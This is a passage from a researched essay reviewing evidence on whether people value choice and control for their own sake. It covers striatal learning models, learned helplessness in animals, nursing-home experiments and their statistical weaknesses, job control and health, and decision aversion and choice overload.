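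Cockburn and colleagues call the preference for free choice a by-product of how the striatum learns. They had been studying how the brain works out which actions led to a reward, and one of the team told Brown University (2014) that the preference "just happened to be the behavioral phenomenon" they expected their model to produce. That counts in the model's favour, since they did not build it to explain a preference they already knew about. But participants were choosing between options, not deciding whether to have a choice, so the experiment shows that free choice makes the chosen item more attractive. For people to like choice itself, the extra value would also have to spread from the items to the act of choosing.

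In the model, the larger updates come from stronger dopamine signals, but Niv and colleagues point out that attention could have the same effect. People may watch more closely when they have to earn a reward than when they follow instructions. In the experiment, people with different versions of a gene involved in dopamine signalling also had different patterns of preference. Niv and colleagues accept that this links the preference to learning in this part of the brain, but not that it identifies the mechanism.

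The memory results in *Autonomy in learning* (2026) fit the attention account. Participants remembered objects better when they could choose. When their choices only loosely determined what they got, this benefit extended even to objects they had not selected. The researchers attribute this to intrinsic motivation, but closer attention to everything on the screen would produce the same result.

Ashby (2026), in *Sense of agency and decision making*, suggests how a feeling of control could strengthen dopamine signals. At any time, about half of the dopamine neurons in one part of the midbrain are silent because another region inhibits them. Ashby proposes that feeling in control reduces this inhibition, so more neurons can respond when something good happens. The theory predicts that control makes gains more valuable, has little effect on losses and makes people take more risks. In a casino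 study Ashby cites, craps players placed more bets when they rolled the dice themselves.

The prediction about losses fits the first of Leotti and Delgado's 2014 experiments better than the second. It also fits poorly with the experiment on shapes and algorithms, where people kept decisions about losses as often as decisions about gains. If the prediction about risk is right, principals in the project game might have been more cautious when pricing gambles than when deciding whether to delegate, and that difference would inflate their premium.

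### A bonus for choosing, and the fear of choosing badly

Munuera and colleagues tested the bonus on 58 people, who first learned how often each of three pictures paid. They then chose repeatedly between a free route, where they could pick either of two pictures, and a forced route, where the computer always selected the third. Participants took the free route 64 percent of the time, even though its better picture paid only as often as the forced one.

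In one block, the forced picture always paid, while the free route offered one picture that always paid and one that never did. Participants took the free route 66 percent of the time, even though they occasionally picked the worthless picture by mistake. Larger positive prediction errors for free choices cannot easily explain this preference. Once people have learned that a picture always pays, wins no longer surprise them, so the learning rules for forced and free options both settle at the same full payoff. A bonus for choice itself could still explain the preference.

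Another 36 people faced a forced picture that paid more and more often:

| Forced picture pays | Best free picture pays | Took the free route |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 68% |
| 85% | 75% | 49% |
| 95% | 75% | 39% |

Munuera and colleagues estimate that people were indifferent between the free and forced routes when the forced picture paid 88 percent of the time, about 17 percent more often than the best free picture. This is close to the 16.7 percent in the project game, but the tasks are so different that the match may be a coincidence. Participants' estimates of how often each picture paid were about equally accurate for free and forced pictures, so they did not choose the free route out of a belief that its pictures paid more.

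Adding the bonus improved the model's fit for 33 of the 41 people in the first group who preferred the free route. But the bonus is estimated from people's choices, so a good fit shows only that money alone does not explain those choices. The bonus could reflect pleasure in choosing, habit or a liking for control.

Attitudes to risk explained much of the variation between people. About 28 percent seemed to judge the free route partly by its worst picture. Suppose such a person gives the best picture a weight of 80 percent and the worst 20 percent, and adds 10 cents for being able to choose. If every picture pays $1 half the time, she values the free route at 60 cents and the forced one at 50, so she takes the free route. If the best free picture always pays and the worst never does, she values the free route at 90 cents and the forced one at $1, so she lets the computer decide. She likes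 choosing but avoids it here because she fears a mistake she would hardly ever make.

### Choosing with less control

The same 36 people also took part in an experiment that reduced their control. On some trials, the computer swapped the picture a participant had selected for the other one. Every picture paid 75 percent of the time, so the swaps did not reduce participants' expected winnings.

Participants took the free route 69 percent of the time when the computer swapped none of their selections. That share was 2.4 percentage points lower when it swapped 15 percent of selections and 5.4 points lower when it swapped 30 percent. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30). More frequent swaps made people less likely to return to the free route after taking the forced one, but did not affect how often they took the free route twice in a row.

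The 2022 preprint had a bolder title, *Choice seeking is motivated by the intrinsic need for personal control*. The published title refers to motivation for choice instead, which fits the results better. If people wanted control over what happened, losing it on almost a third of trials should have deterred more of them. They may have been content with partial control, or they may mainly have liked making a selection, like the students in Israel who enjoyed opening boxes without feeling much more in control.

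After a swap, participants usually repeated their selection whether or not they had been rewarded. Munuera and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to keep control. A simpler explanation is that the outcome came from the other picture, so participants saw no reason to change their minds about the one they had chosen.

Other work suggests that people do care whether their actions have effects. Ly and colleagues cite an experiment in which people preferred free choice more strongly when the options led to outcomes that differed more. *How agency shapes behavior and performance* (Karsh, 2026) describes evidence that people favour actions that produce an immediate sensory effect. This preference resembles White's effectance motive, which gives no particular reason to value decision rights.

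### From brain activity to value

Anyone who concludes from these scans that people value control for its own sake must infer first that the activity reflects reward, and then that people value the reward for itself.

The first step is a reverse inference, which means working out a mental state from brain activity. The inference is weaker the more often the same activity occurs without that state, and both the striatum and the prefrontal cortex respond to several things besides reward. In a hypothetical case, the striatum responds in 80 percent of experiments where people feel rewarded and in 40 percent of those where they do not. If the two kinds of experiment are equally common, a response raises the probability of reward only from 50 to 67 percent.

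- In *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub* (2026), a study of monkeys, signals in the ventral striatum began by reflecting an option's value and came to reflect which option the animal would choose. A response to a choice cue might therefore be partly about selecting.
- Shapiro and Grafton (2020), in *Subjective value then confidence in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, scanned 28 people as they considered offers of money combined with painful shocks. The region tracked the value of the offer while people considered it, and their confidence once they committed themselves. Control may make people more confident as well as better pleased.
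- Control usually makes events more predictable. *Controllability changes pain perception by increasing the precision of expectations* (2025) compared unpredictable pain with pain whose intensity participants knew in advance, because either they or a computer had chosen it. Activity in many areas was lower when people knew what was coming. Without the computer's choices as a comparison, the researchers could have mistaken the effect of predictability for an effect of control.

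Participants also said they liked the choice cues and gave up money for control, which strengthens the evidence from brain scans that choice is rewarding. It is harder to show that people value choice for its own sake. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex responds to money, which people want mostly for what it buys, so a response there cannot show that people value something for its own sake. The striatum also responds to learned signals. If a light regularly comes before juice, an animal's dopamine neurons begin to respond to the light, although the light is worth nothing without the juice. If people learn to like choice because it usually leads to good outcomes, the chance to choose could be the same kind of signal.

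One result even suggests that people value control as a means to an end. In *Neurocomputational mechanism of controllability inference under a multi-agent setting* (2021), the prefrontal signal for the difference in value between two options was stronger when participants expected to have control. This would make sense if participants were preparing to use that control, since comparing options is worthwhile only when the choice affects the outcome.

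A motive that exists because it is useful can still be an end in itself for whoever has it, as with the taste for sweet things. Some AI researchers give learning systems an internal reward for "empowerment", which is roughly the range of outcomes a system can reliably bring about. A system with four buttons that produce four different results has more empowerment than one whose buttons all do the same thing. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) explains that this reward helps systems explore and understand their surroundings, and argues that seeking empowerment and learning about causes go together. The designers include the reward because it is useful, but the system pursues empowerment without first working out what benefits it will bring.

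Brain scans add to the behavioural evidence by detecting a response at the moment a choice becomes available. This response would be harder to fake out of politeness than an answer to a question. Scans also help to explain differences between people. In the 2014 experiment that mixed gains and losses, participants who liked choosing on loss trials tended to have a stronger striatal response to the choice cue, even though the group as a whole had no preference.

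Researchers could test whether people have learned to like choice by measuring the same response before and after a long series of trials in which people's own choices paid less than the computer's. A weaker response to the choice cue afterward would suggest learning. An unchanged response wouldn't rule learning out, because an hour in the scanner may be too short to undo a habit formed over decades.

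## Helplessness, nursing homes and locus of control

Brain scans capture the few seconds before a choice, but psychologists have also studied the effects of control over days, months and years. They have taken control away from animals, given it to nursing-home residents and compared the health of people with more or less of it. Writers often cite this work as evidence that people need control.

### Dogs that could stop the shocks

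In the 1960s, two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania gave dogs 64 foot shocks, each paired with a tone. The dogs later failed to learn a very easy escape, jumping a low hurdle to end a shock. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) recounts that dropping the tone made no difference. One of the students, Bruce Overmier, speculated with Martin Seligman that the dogs had learned helplessness, and no longer tried to escape because nothing they did had stopped the earlier shocks.

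Seligman and Steven Maier tested this idea in 1967 with three groups of dogs:

| Group | First stage | Later, in the hurdle box |
|---|---|---|
| Escapable shock | Each dog could end a shock by pressing a panel | Learned to escape |
| Inescapable shock | Each dog's shocks started and stopped with those of a partner in the first group | Failed to learn |
| No shock | Nothing | Learned to escape |

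The first two groups received physically identical shocks, so the shocks alone could not explain why only one group failed. In a further experiment, dogs that had first experienced escapable shocks still learned to jump the hurdle after later inescapable ones, an effect Seligman and Maier called immunization.

They defined control by comparing the chance of an outcome when the animal acts with the chance when it doesn't. Suppose lift doors close within five seconds 80 percent of the time when someone presses the button, and 80 percent of the time when nobody does. The button gives no control, although the doors usually close after someone presses it. A person has to notice what happens when nobody presses the button to discover this. Seligman and Maier argued that the dogs had made this kind of comparison and expected their actions to be useless in future too.

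The design does not separate control from predictability. A dog that presses the panel can tell that the shock is about to stop, while its partner has no warning, so some of the benefit may have come from knowing when the shock would end.

### Passivity as the default

The original theory could not easily explain why the helplessness wore off after two or three days, or why inescapable shock also made animals more fearful and disturbed their sleep. In 2016 Maier and Seligman reversed their account. They now think that animals respond passively to prolonged bad events by default, and have to learn that they have control.

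The evidence comes mostly from male rats that can end shocks to the tail by turning a wheel. As Baratta and colleagues explain, prolonged shock strongly activates cells that release serotonin in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small structure in the brainstem. These cells then make the rat passive and fearful. Blocking the activation during the shocks prevents later passivity, and activating the cells with drugs makes rats passive without any shock. The passivity fades within days because the cells stay oversensitive only that long.

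When a rat can stop the shocks, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and inhibits the serotonin cells. The experience also changes how the prefrontal cortex responds to later shocks, which explains immunization. Something similar may happen in people. Ly and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who could escape shocks unlearned their fear faster afterward than people who received inescapable shocks at the same rate.

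*Trauma-Informed Design of Supported Housing*, a review for housing designers, takes the revision to mean that humans and animals expect by default to have no control. The rat experiments don't establish this, because a brainstem response can make an animal passive whether or not it expects anything.

In the revised account, the shocks themselves do the damage, rather than the loss of control, and control protects against only part of it. Rats that can stop the shocks have the same stress-hormone response as rats that cannot, lose as much of their taste for sugar, and run as little on their exercise wheels. Baratta and colleagues conclude that controllable stress is not simply less unpleasant than uncontrollable stress. If animals found control rewarding in itself, one might expect it to reduce these effects too, although hormones are a poor guide to how an experience feels.

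Control over good things may matter as well. Ly and colleagues cite work in which young monkeys that controlled the delivery of rewards later coped more actively with stress. Monkeys that received rewards regardless of what they did became more anxious and explored less. But none of these experiments made an animal give up food or comfort to keep control. The pigeon and rat experiments on choice could have done so by making the free-choice route provide less food.

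### Choices and houseplants

Ellen Langer, who ran the lottery-ticket experiments, and Judith Rodin tested whether more control would help elderly residents of a Connecticut nursing home. In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), they proposed that many nursing home residents are in poor condition partly because they have almost no decisions to make. If so, giving them decisions might reverse some of the decline.

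According to *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* in the World Database of Happiness, Langer and Rodin picked two nursing home floors with similar residents and randomly assigned a treatment to each. The home's administrator then held a meeting on each floor. She told residents of the fourth floor that they were responsible for themselves, and those on the second that the staff were responsible for them.

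Fourth-floor residents also got real choices. They could decide where to meet guests and which activities to do (Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness*, 2010), and how to arrange their furniture (*Flipping Patients and Frames*). Each received a houseplant to look after. Second-floor residents received plants too, but the nurses watered them.

Over the next three weeks, residents on the fourth floor improved more than those on the second in alertness, active participation and general well-being. Staff ratings of happiness, available for 45 residents, rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second, a difference in change of 0.49 points. But the fourth floor was already 0.32 points ahead before the meetings.

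Rodin and Langer returned after 18 months and published the results in 1977. Nurses still rated the group with more responsibility more favourably, but the difference in deaths drew the most attention. Seven of the 47 residents in that group had died (15 percent), compared with 13 of 44 in the other group (30 percent).

They reported that this difference had a z-score of 3.14, meaning it was 3.14 times its standard error. By the usual convention, anything above 1.96 is statistically significant. A year later they published a correction, in which they described the result as "only marginally significant" and called for more caution. The corrected z-score was 1.73, as Hall quotes it in *Hotels and houseplants*, or 1.74 according to the psychologist Christopher Green, who looked up the correction during a mailing-list discussion. Green (2014) gives the probability of such a large difference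 arising by chance as about 8 percent, and doubts that a leading journal would have published the finding with that figure.

Hall goes too far in the other direction by concluding that there was "no true effect on mortality". A standard 95 percent confidence interval based on the same death counts runs from 2 percentage points more deaths in the group with more responsibility to 32 points fewer. The study was too small to distinguish no effect from a very large one.

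The correction reached few readers. The psychologist James Coyne counted 848 citations of the study and six of the correction, the trade publication McKnight's reported in *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month’s LeadingAge conference?* Harvard Magazine repeated the claim about longer lives 32 years after the correction appeared. *The distinctiveness of human aging II*, published in August 2026, still cites Langer and Rodin's work as having shown health benefits.

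### Two floors and ninety-one people

Even the corrected figure overstates the evidence, because it is calculated as if Langer and Rodin had assigned each of the 91 residents to a condition separately, when they assigned two whole floors.

People on the same floor share nurses, air, meals and infections. If flu reached the second floor one winter and killed four residents, the test would treat the deaths as independent even though a single outbreak caused them all. Hall suggests other ways the floors might have differed. One floor could have had better staff or more sunlight, or the fitter residents might have lived higher up because they could manage the stairs. That last suggestion fits the direction of the result, since the group with more responsibility lived on the fourth floor.

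Statisticians adjust for this by calculating how many independent people a group is worth:

effective number of people = actual number ÷ (1 + (people per floor − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ measures how much people on the same floor resemble each other, from 0 (no more than strangers do) to 1 (completely). With an average of 45.5 people per floor, the mortality result changes as follows:

| Resemblance within a floor (ρ) | Effective number of people | z-score |
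|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 | 1.74 |
| 0.02 | 48 | 1.27 |
| 0.05 | 28 | 0.97 |

Nobody can tell from this study which row is right, because with only one floor per treatment, every difference between the treatments is also a difference between the floors. Random assignment helps very little, since two floors can be assigned in only two ways. If the fourth floor was going to have fewer deaths anyway, it still had an even chance of getting the treatment that was then credited with the difference. With ten floors, there would have been 252 ways to pick five for the treatment, and few of them would have put all the healthier floors in the same group.

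Later researchers have randomly assigned more groups. In *An intervention targeting fundamental values among caregivers at residential facilities*, Roos, Silén and colleagues (2016) ran a Swedish trial with 27 units at 12 facilities, randomly assigning whole units within each municipality. They trained caregivers instead of giving residents choices directly, so their trial is more useful as a model for study design than as a test of Langer and Rodin's claim.

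### A bird feeder in place of the plant

Langer and Rodin changed several things at once. Residents on the fourth floor got a speech, some choices and a plant to care for, any of which could have helped. Residents on the second floor heard a speech about depending on the staff, which might have made them worse off.

Banziger and Roush (1983) included a group that heard no speech. They divided 40 nursing-home residents in Ohio into three groups and measured happiness two weeks before the speeches and three weeks after. The World Database of Happiness, in *Study Banziger & Roush (1983)*, gives these averages:

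| What residents were told | Happiness, rated by residents | Happiness, rated by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Make your own decisions, and look after a bird feeder | 4.07 to 5.42 | 5.86 to 7.43 |
| Your happiness is our responsibility | 3.61 to 3.69 | 4.92 to 5.84 |
| Nothing | 3.83 to 3.67 | 4.50 to 6.25 |

Residents' own ratings favour the speech about taking charge of their lives, and show no sign that the speech about depending on staff did harm. But residents who had just heard the first speech may have felt they ought to report being happier. Staff ratings could have provided a check on this, but staff saw the largest improvement, 1.75 points, in the residents who had received no intervention.

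The feeder also gave residents little control. They had to tell the staff when the food ran low, which is more a duty than a decision. The feeder may have helped them by giving them birds to watch.

### Visits that stopped

Richard Schulz (1976) came closer to isolating control. He divided 40 residents of a retirement home into four groups and arranged for college students to visit three of the groups. The first group decided when the visits took place and how long they lasted. The second had no say but knew the schedule in advance, and the third received visits without warning.

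After about two months, residents who controlled the visits were healthier, more active and happier than those who received surprise visits or none. But residents who only knew the schedule did about as well as those who set it. Schulz had ten people per group, so he could have missed a moderate advantage of control, but he found no evidence that control helped beyond making the visits predictable. Predictability may also explain why the dogs benefited from being able to stop their shocks.

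Schulz and Barbara Hanusa (1978) followed the residents for up to three and a half years after the visits ended. One of their measures was zest for life, rated on a nine-point scale from "completely hopeless" to "extremely enthusiastic about life" (World Database of Happiness, *Study Schulz & Hartman-Hanusa (1978)*). Residents who had controlled or predicted the visits declined sharply once the programme ended, while the other two groups stayed about the same.

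One interpretation is that giving people control and then taking it away can be worse than never giving it. Reactance theory predicts this, since people resist losing a freedom more than they miss one they never had. But residents who had known the visiting schedule without controlling it also declined, so the loss of control cannot be the whole explanation. Both groups also lost visitors they had been able to look forward to.

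Schulz and Hanusa suggested that people's beliefs about the source of their control matter. Langer and Rodin's residents heard that they were capable of running their own lives, and could go on believing it after the researchers left. Schulz's residents had control only over a visitor, and lost it when the visits stopped. This could explain why the benefits of one programme seemed to last and those of the other did not. But so could chance, since Langer and Rodin studied only two floors of one home and Schulz studied only 40 residents of another.

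Anyone who tests such a programme should therefore plan for what happens after it ends. If a home lets residents plan their own days for a three-month trial and then returns to the old timetable, the residents may end up worse off than if there had been no trial.

### Locus of control

While the experiments changed how much control people had, a much larger body of research measures how much control people believe they have and then tracks what happens to them.

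Julian Rotter introduced locus of control in 1966. People with an external locus believe that outside forces, such as chance, fate or powerful others, control what happens to them (Neupert and Bellingtier, *Control and cognition*, 2020). Researchers have since added many related measures, including self-efficacy (the belief that one can do what a situation requires) and sense of control, and results from different measures are not always comparable.

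Cecilia Cheng and colleagues (2013) combined 152 samples from 18 cultural regions, covering 33,224 adults. People with a more external locus of control had more symptoms of depression and anxiety. The correlation was about 0.3 for each, which corresponds to about 9 percent of the variation in symptoms. The link with anxiety was weaker in collectivist societies, but the link with depression was about as strong as elsewhere.

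The cultural difference matters because much of the other evidence comes from the United States. Margie Lachman's review, *Perceived Control Over Aging-Related Declines*, describes the belief that people control what happens to them as a hallmark of American culture. Believing that events are beyond one's control may be more distressing where most people believe the opposite.

*A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents' Experiences* found that residents' wellness had a correlation of 0.33 with autonomy and −0.16 with being controlled. But it uses "autonomy" in the sense of self-determination theory, so residents could score high while gladly leaving most decisions to the staff. The 0.33 correlation is therefore not evidence that making decisions is good for them.

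### Job control, heart disease and death

Job control is the say people have over how they do their work. The best-known evidence on it comes from Whitehall II, a study of 10,308 civil servants in London that began in 1985. Hans Bosma and colleagues (1997) compared people who reported low job control on two occasions about three years apart with people who reported high control both times. The low-control group's odds of developing coronary heart disease were 1.93 times as high, with a plausible range from 1.34 to 2.77. If 4 percent of people with high control developed the disease, this would mean that 7.4 percent of people with low control did.

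Workers with little control over their jobs tend to have low rank, and low-ranking workers are also paid less and often had harder childhoods. Bosma and colleagues found that rank did not explain the association between low control and heart disease. In a companion paper, Michael Marmot and colleagues (1997) asked whether control could explain the effect of rank. The odds of heart disease were 1.5 times as high for men in the lowest grades as for men in the highest. After the researchers adjusted for job control, height and standard risk factors, the ratio fell to 0.95, and job control contributed most to the drop.

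This result may mean that low control is one way low rank damages the heart. But a question about control at work may also be a good measure of someone's position in life, including things the official grade misses. Adjusting for it would then remove the effect of rank even if control had no effect on the heart.

Larger studies suggest a smaller effect, although they often measure something slightly different. Mika Kivimäki and colleagues (2012) combined data on nearly 200,000 people from 13 European cohorts. People with job strain, defined as high demands with low control, were 23 percent more likely to develop heart disease during the studies.

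In *Worked to Death*, Erik Gonzalez-Mulé and Bethany Cockburn (2017) followed 2,363 people in Wisconsin for seven years. High job demands went with 15 percent higher odds of dying among people whose jobs gave them little control, but 34 percent lower odds among those with a lot of control. Control may help mainly because it lets people handle a heavy workload in a way that suits them, such as by resting when tired.

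Nicholas Turiano and colleagues (2014) followed 6,135 American adults for 14 years and found that people who felt more in control of their lives in general were less likely to die during that time, but only if they had little education. The association remained after the researchers accounted for people's health and habits. Educated people may have other advantages, such as money and good medical care, that protect them whether or not they feel in control.

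Poor health can also produce such an association, because ill people both feel less in control and die sooner. Suppose a study follows 100 healthy people, of whom 80 feel in control, and 100 frail people, of whom 30 do. Over ten years, 5 percent of the healthy people and 20 percent of the frail people die, and feeling in control makes no difference to anyone:

| | Healthy | Frail | Deaths | Death rate |
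|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feel in control | 80 | 30 | 4 + 6 = 10 | 9.1% |
| Do not feel in control | 20 | 70 | 1 + 14 = 15 | 16.7% |

Differences in health create the illusion that a feeling of control cuts the death rate almost in half. Comparing healthy people only with other healthy people would remove the illusion, but researchers can do this only as well as they can measure health. Early heart disease, for example, can make someone tired and discouraged years before a doctor finds it.

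### Whether control is good for people or wanted by them

If control does improve health, it probably does so mostly through what people do with it. Lachman lists being physically active and using memory strategies among the links between feeling in control and doing well. Someone who thinks exercise will prevent a fall is more likely to exercise.

Such a benefit is part of the instrumental value of control. Suppose managing her own pension would keep the woman's mind active and add a year to her life, and she would pay $50,000 for that year. Keeping the decision costs her $40,000 in expected savings, so its net instrumental value is now $10,000. She would keep it even if she did not value control for its own sake.

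What people want can also differ from what is good for them. A resident who became livelier after the administrator's speech might still have said she would rather leave everything to the staff. Residents in the nursing-home studies were never asked to give up anything for their choices.

Health effects would be more direct evidence of what people want if people became ill because they had lost something they cared about. This may have happened to the residents who declined after their visits stopped, although they may have cared about the visitors rather than about controlling the visits. The rat experiments don't provide this kind of evidence, because serotonin cells can make a rat passive whether or not it wanted the wheel.

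The decisions in the nursing homes were also easy. Residents arranged their furniture and watered plants, and little could go wrong if they chose badly. Even if those choices did them good, they might not have benefited from having to choose between two risky operations.

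## Evidence that people often prefer not to choose

People may dread a decision when every option is bad, as in a choice between two risky operations, or when they would blame themselves for a mistake. Decision aversion is a preference for getting an outcome without deciding on it. Beattie, Baron and colleagues (1994), in *Psychological determinants of decision attitude*, found both decision aversion and its opposite, decision seeking, in hypothetical scenarios. They named regret, blame and a wish for equity as causes of decision aversion. For example, a father with one concert ticket and two daughters might be glad to toss a coin instead of choosing between them.

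For someone who feels this way, deciding has a negative intrinsic value, and she would give something up to avoid it.

### Parents of dying infants

*Tragic Choices* (Botti, Orfali and Iyengar, 2009) analysed interviews with 19 parents whose babies had died after life support was stopped. The American parents had made that decision themselves, while doctors had made it for the French parents. The American parents often spoke of guilt, and one said she felt she had "played a part in an execution". The French parents never mentioned guilt and seemed to cope better. But the hospitals also differed in other ways. For instance, medical staff changed more often in the American hospitals.

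To isolate the effect of deciding, Botti and colleagues asked students at Cornell University to imagine that they had a premature baby on a ventilator. Some students chose whether to end the treatment, and others read that the doctors had decided to end it. The table compares students who chose to end it with those for whom the doctors decided, on scales from 1 to 9:

| | Student decided | Doctors decided and explained both options | Doctors decided and mentioned only one option |
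|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feelings | 7.35 | 6.61 | 7.53 |
| Liked having, or not having, to decide | 1.60 | 6.54 | 5.77 |
| Would rather swap | 2.74 | 4.76 | 4.48 |

Students who had to decide hated it, yet they were less willing to give up the decision than the other students were to take it on. Botti and colleagues suggest that those who had to decide may have felt a moral duty to do so. If so, people can value making a decision for reasons other than enjoyment.

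In another of the experiments, some students read that the doctors saw no option but to end the treatment. Among them, those who decided felt no worse than those who did not (6.81 against 6.89). Botti and colleagues think the doctors' opinion made the deciders feel less responsible. But this explains only part of the change. Deciders who read the opinion scored 0.6 points lower on negative feelings than deciders who did not, while non-deciders who read it scored 0.5 points higher than non-deciders who did not.

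### Handing over choices people might regret

Few decisions are this painful, but people also hand over ordinary ones. Steffel and Williams (2017), in *Delegating Decisions*, let people choose for themselves or leave the choice to someone else, such as a doctor or a friend. Only the earphones and jelly beans were real:

| Decision | What made it harder | Handed over when easy | Handed over when hard |
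|---|---|---|---|
| Earphones to keep | Two similar pairs | 11% | 28% |
| Jelly bean to taste | 25 flavours instead of 5 | 17% | 28% |
| Surgery after a car crash | Medical jargon | 20% | 38% |
| New doctor | A trade-off between office hours and waiting times | 29% | 44% |
| Film, with a friend who had seen neither | Two films the person ranked closely | 30% | 54% |
| Film, with a friend who had seen both | Two films the person ranked closely | 57% | 79% |

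Most people kept every decision except the choice of film. But many more handed a friend the hard decisions than the easy ones, even when the friend knew no more about the films than they did.

Steffel and Williams conclude that people delegate hard choices to avoid feeling responsible for a mistake. Some of their experiments have a simpler explanation: people lose less by delegating when the options are similar in value. Suppose a student values one pair of earphones at $20 and another at $10. If the experimenter picks at random, she gets $15 of value on average, which is $5 less than if she chose for herself. If she values the pairs at $20 and $19, she loses only 50 cents on average, so she might delegate even if she had no fear of regret.

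The surgery experiment avoids this problem, because both groups read about the same options and only the wording differed. But jargon also makes a decision more work. Of the people who read the jargon, 41 percent answered all three questions about the scenario correctly, compared with 72 percent of those who read plain language. Some may have skimmed the text and left the decision to the doctor. Skimming can't be the whole explanation, since jargon also increased delegation among people who answered all three correctly, from 14 to 38 percent.

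In an experiment with imaginary ice cream, people who expected more regret were more willing to let the server choose. Expected disappointment had no such direct link. However, expected regret accounted for only a small part of the effect that the difficulty of the choice had on this willingness. The rest of the effect was several times as large, and could include a wish to save effort.

It is also unclear whether delegating protects people from regret. *Decision avoidance and post-decision regret* (2023), a systematic review, found clear evidence that sticking with the status quo can reduce regret, but no clear evidence that other ways of avoiding a decision do.

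### Why people still keep decisions about losses

These results seem to conflict with the experiment on shapes and algorithms, where people gave up money to keep making decisions about losses themselves. If people avoid decisions that could go badly, they should have been keen to let the algorithm decide.

One likely reason they weren't is that a participant who picked the wrong shape never found out, so she had little to regret. She also had at most £10 at stake on each trial, and picking a shape did not require her to give up one thing she valued for another.

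Whether people avoid choosing may also depend less on how bad the options are than on how hard the choice is. In the ice-cream experiment, people were about as willing to let the server choose between two flavours they disliked as between two they liked. In some settings people even seek out risky choices. *'Tis better to choose and lose than to never choose at all* (Ashby, Rakow and Yechiam, 2017) offered people risky options and a safe one that paid nothing. More people took the risks when it described the safe option as watching the results without choosing, though this may be because watching sounded dull.

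The bereaved parents and the students in the vignettes disliked deciding but were reluctant to give up the decision. Steffel and Williams point out that Botti and colleagues assigned students to decide or not, while their own participants could hand over the choice voluntarily. Students who were not allowed to decide may have wanted the decision because someone had taken it from them, as reactance theory predicts. This does not explain why the students who had the decision were unwilling to give it up. A sense of duty could explain their reluctance, and few people would feel such a duty when choosing their own ice cream.

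### Jam, chocolate and tea

The best-known evidence against choice comes from a California supermarket where Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table with either 24 or 6 jams. They reported in 2000 that about 60 percent of passing shoppers stopped at the larger display and 40 percent at the smaller one. Of those who stopped, 3 percent bought jam after seeing the larger display and 30 percent after seeing the smaller one. About 2 of every 100 passing shoppers therefore bought jam when the table had 24 jams, and about 12 when it had 6.

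The jam study became the standard example of choice overload, the idea that too many options make people less likely to choose or less happy with what they get. But Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues (2010) combined 50 experiments, with about 5,000 participants in total, and found an average effect of almost zero. The results varied widely, with more options helping in some experiments and hurting in others. Collins (2014), in *Not the jam study again*, argued that speakers at behavioural science events should retire the story or heavily qualify it.

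Alexander Chernev and colleagues (2015) then looked for the conditions that produce overload. In 99 comparisons with about 7,000 participants, large sets of options were more likely to cause overload when the options were hard to compare, the task was difficult, people did not know what they wanted, or they had to pick something rather than browse.

Choice overload is weak evidence that people want someone else to decide. It concerns the number of options, and a shopper who prefers a selection of six jams to one of 24 may still insist on choosing for herself. If she leaves without buying any, she may not have needed jam.

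An experiment by Steffel and Williams comes closer to the question. They asked students to imagine a tea shop with 6 or 30 teas. Some could only buy a tea or leave, while others could also tell an assistant which teas they were considering and buy the one the assistant recommended. The share who bought tea was:

| | No assistant | Assistant available |
|---|---|---|
| 6 teas | 64% | 61% |
| 30 teas | 37% | 86% |

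When there were 30 teas, many students apparently wanted tea but did not want to make the final decision. The purchases were imaginary and the analysis included only 132 students, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Students who used the assistant still kept some control, because they drew up the shortlist.

### Choice, motivation and effort

Erika Patall, Harris Cooper and Jorgean Robinson (2008) combined 41 studies and found that giving people choices increased their intrinsic motivation (interest in a task for its own sake), effort and performance. The effect on motivation was stronger in children than in adults. It was also stronger when the choice had little to do with the task, such as what colour of pen to use, which people are unlikely to regret.

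The effect of choice was largest when the comparison group was under the most pressure to do as the experimenter wished. Part of the apparent benefit may therefore come from the harm that pressure did to the comparison group. If so, the studies fit self-determination theory better than the claim that people want to make as many decisions as possible.

In *Control and Effort Costs Influence the Motivational Consequences of Choice*, Sullivan-Toole, Richey and Tricomi (2017) tested whether choice still helps when a task takes effort. Students at Rutgers University played a video game in which they charged a weapon by quickly pressing a key 11 to 20 or 21 to 30 times. Sometimes they could choose between two weapons, but in two of the experiments both weapons always required the same range of key presses. This choice gave them no real control, and it didn't improve their performance or make them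 like the weapons more.

In the last experiment, some choices were between an easy weapon and a hard one. Students then succeeded slightly more often after choosing between two weapons that needed the same effort than when they had no choice. With hard weapons, the success rates were 95.5 percent and 93.6 percent. But students liked the weapons they had chosen no better than the others. The performance benefit is also fragile, because it appeared only after the researchers left out the choices between an easy and a hard weapon. An analysis of all the trials found no significant difference.

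The effort in this game came from pressing keys, so the experiments can't show whether deciding itself is tiring. An experiment on sweets, described in the University of Cincinnati's *UC Research Sheds Light on Why We Avoid Making Decisions* (2016), is more relevant. People could take a default sweet that was not their favourite or pick one from a bag that might contain their favourite. Those who wanted to settle the matter took the default, accepting a sweet they liked less to avoid a decision. This is the reverse of a control premium, though a very small one.

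### When someone close decides

In most of these experiments, the other person was a stranger or an expert. People may feel differently about a decision made by someone close to them, and whether they do may depend on their culture. In 1999 Iyengar and Lepper compared Anglo-American and Asian American children, all aged about seven to nine, in San Francisco. Some children picked the word puzzles they would solve, some worked on puzzles picked by the experimenter, and others worked on puzzles they believed their mothers had picked.

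Anglo-American children solved the most puzzles and kept playing longest in their free time when they picked for themselves. Asian American children did best when they thought their mothers had picked. A second experiment used a computer game about space travel, in which someone had to choose details such as the name of the player's ship. Asian American children were most motivated when their classmates chose, while Anglo-American children again preferred their own choices.

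Neither group did well when a stranger chose. The Asian American children therefore cared who decided, and may have seen a choice by their mothers or classmates as partly their own. But the experiments measured motivation and did not let the children pay to keep or give up a choice. They also involved two groups of children in one country, so they are weak evidence about adults elsewhere. When Freundt and Herz compared adults in different countries, the differences did not follow measures of individualism.

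By custom, the bereaved American parents had made the medical decision themselves, while doctors had made it for the French parents. Parents in both countries were ambivalent. Some Americans wished they had not had to decide, and some French parents thought the doctors should have involved them more.

### Giving up choice for security

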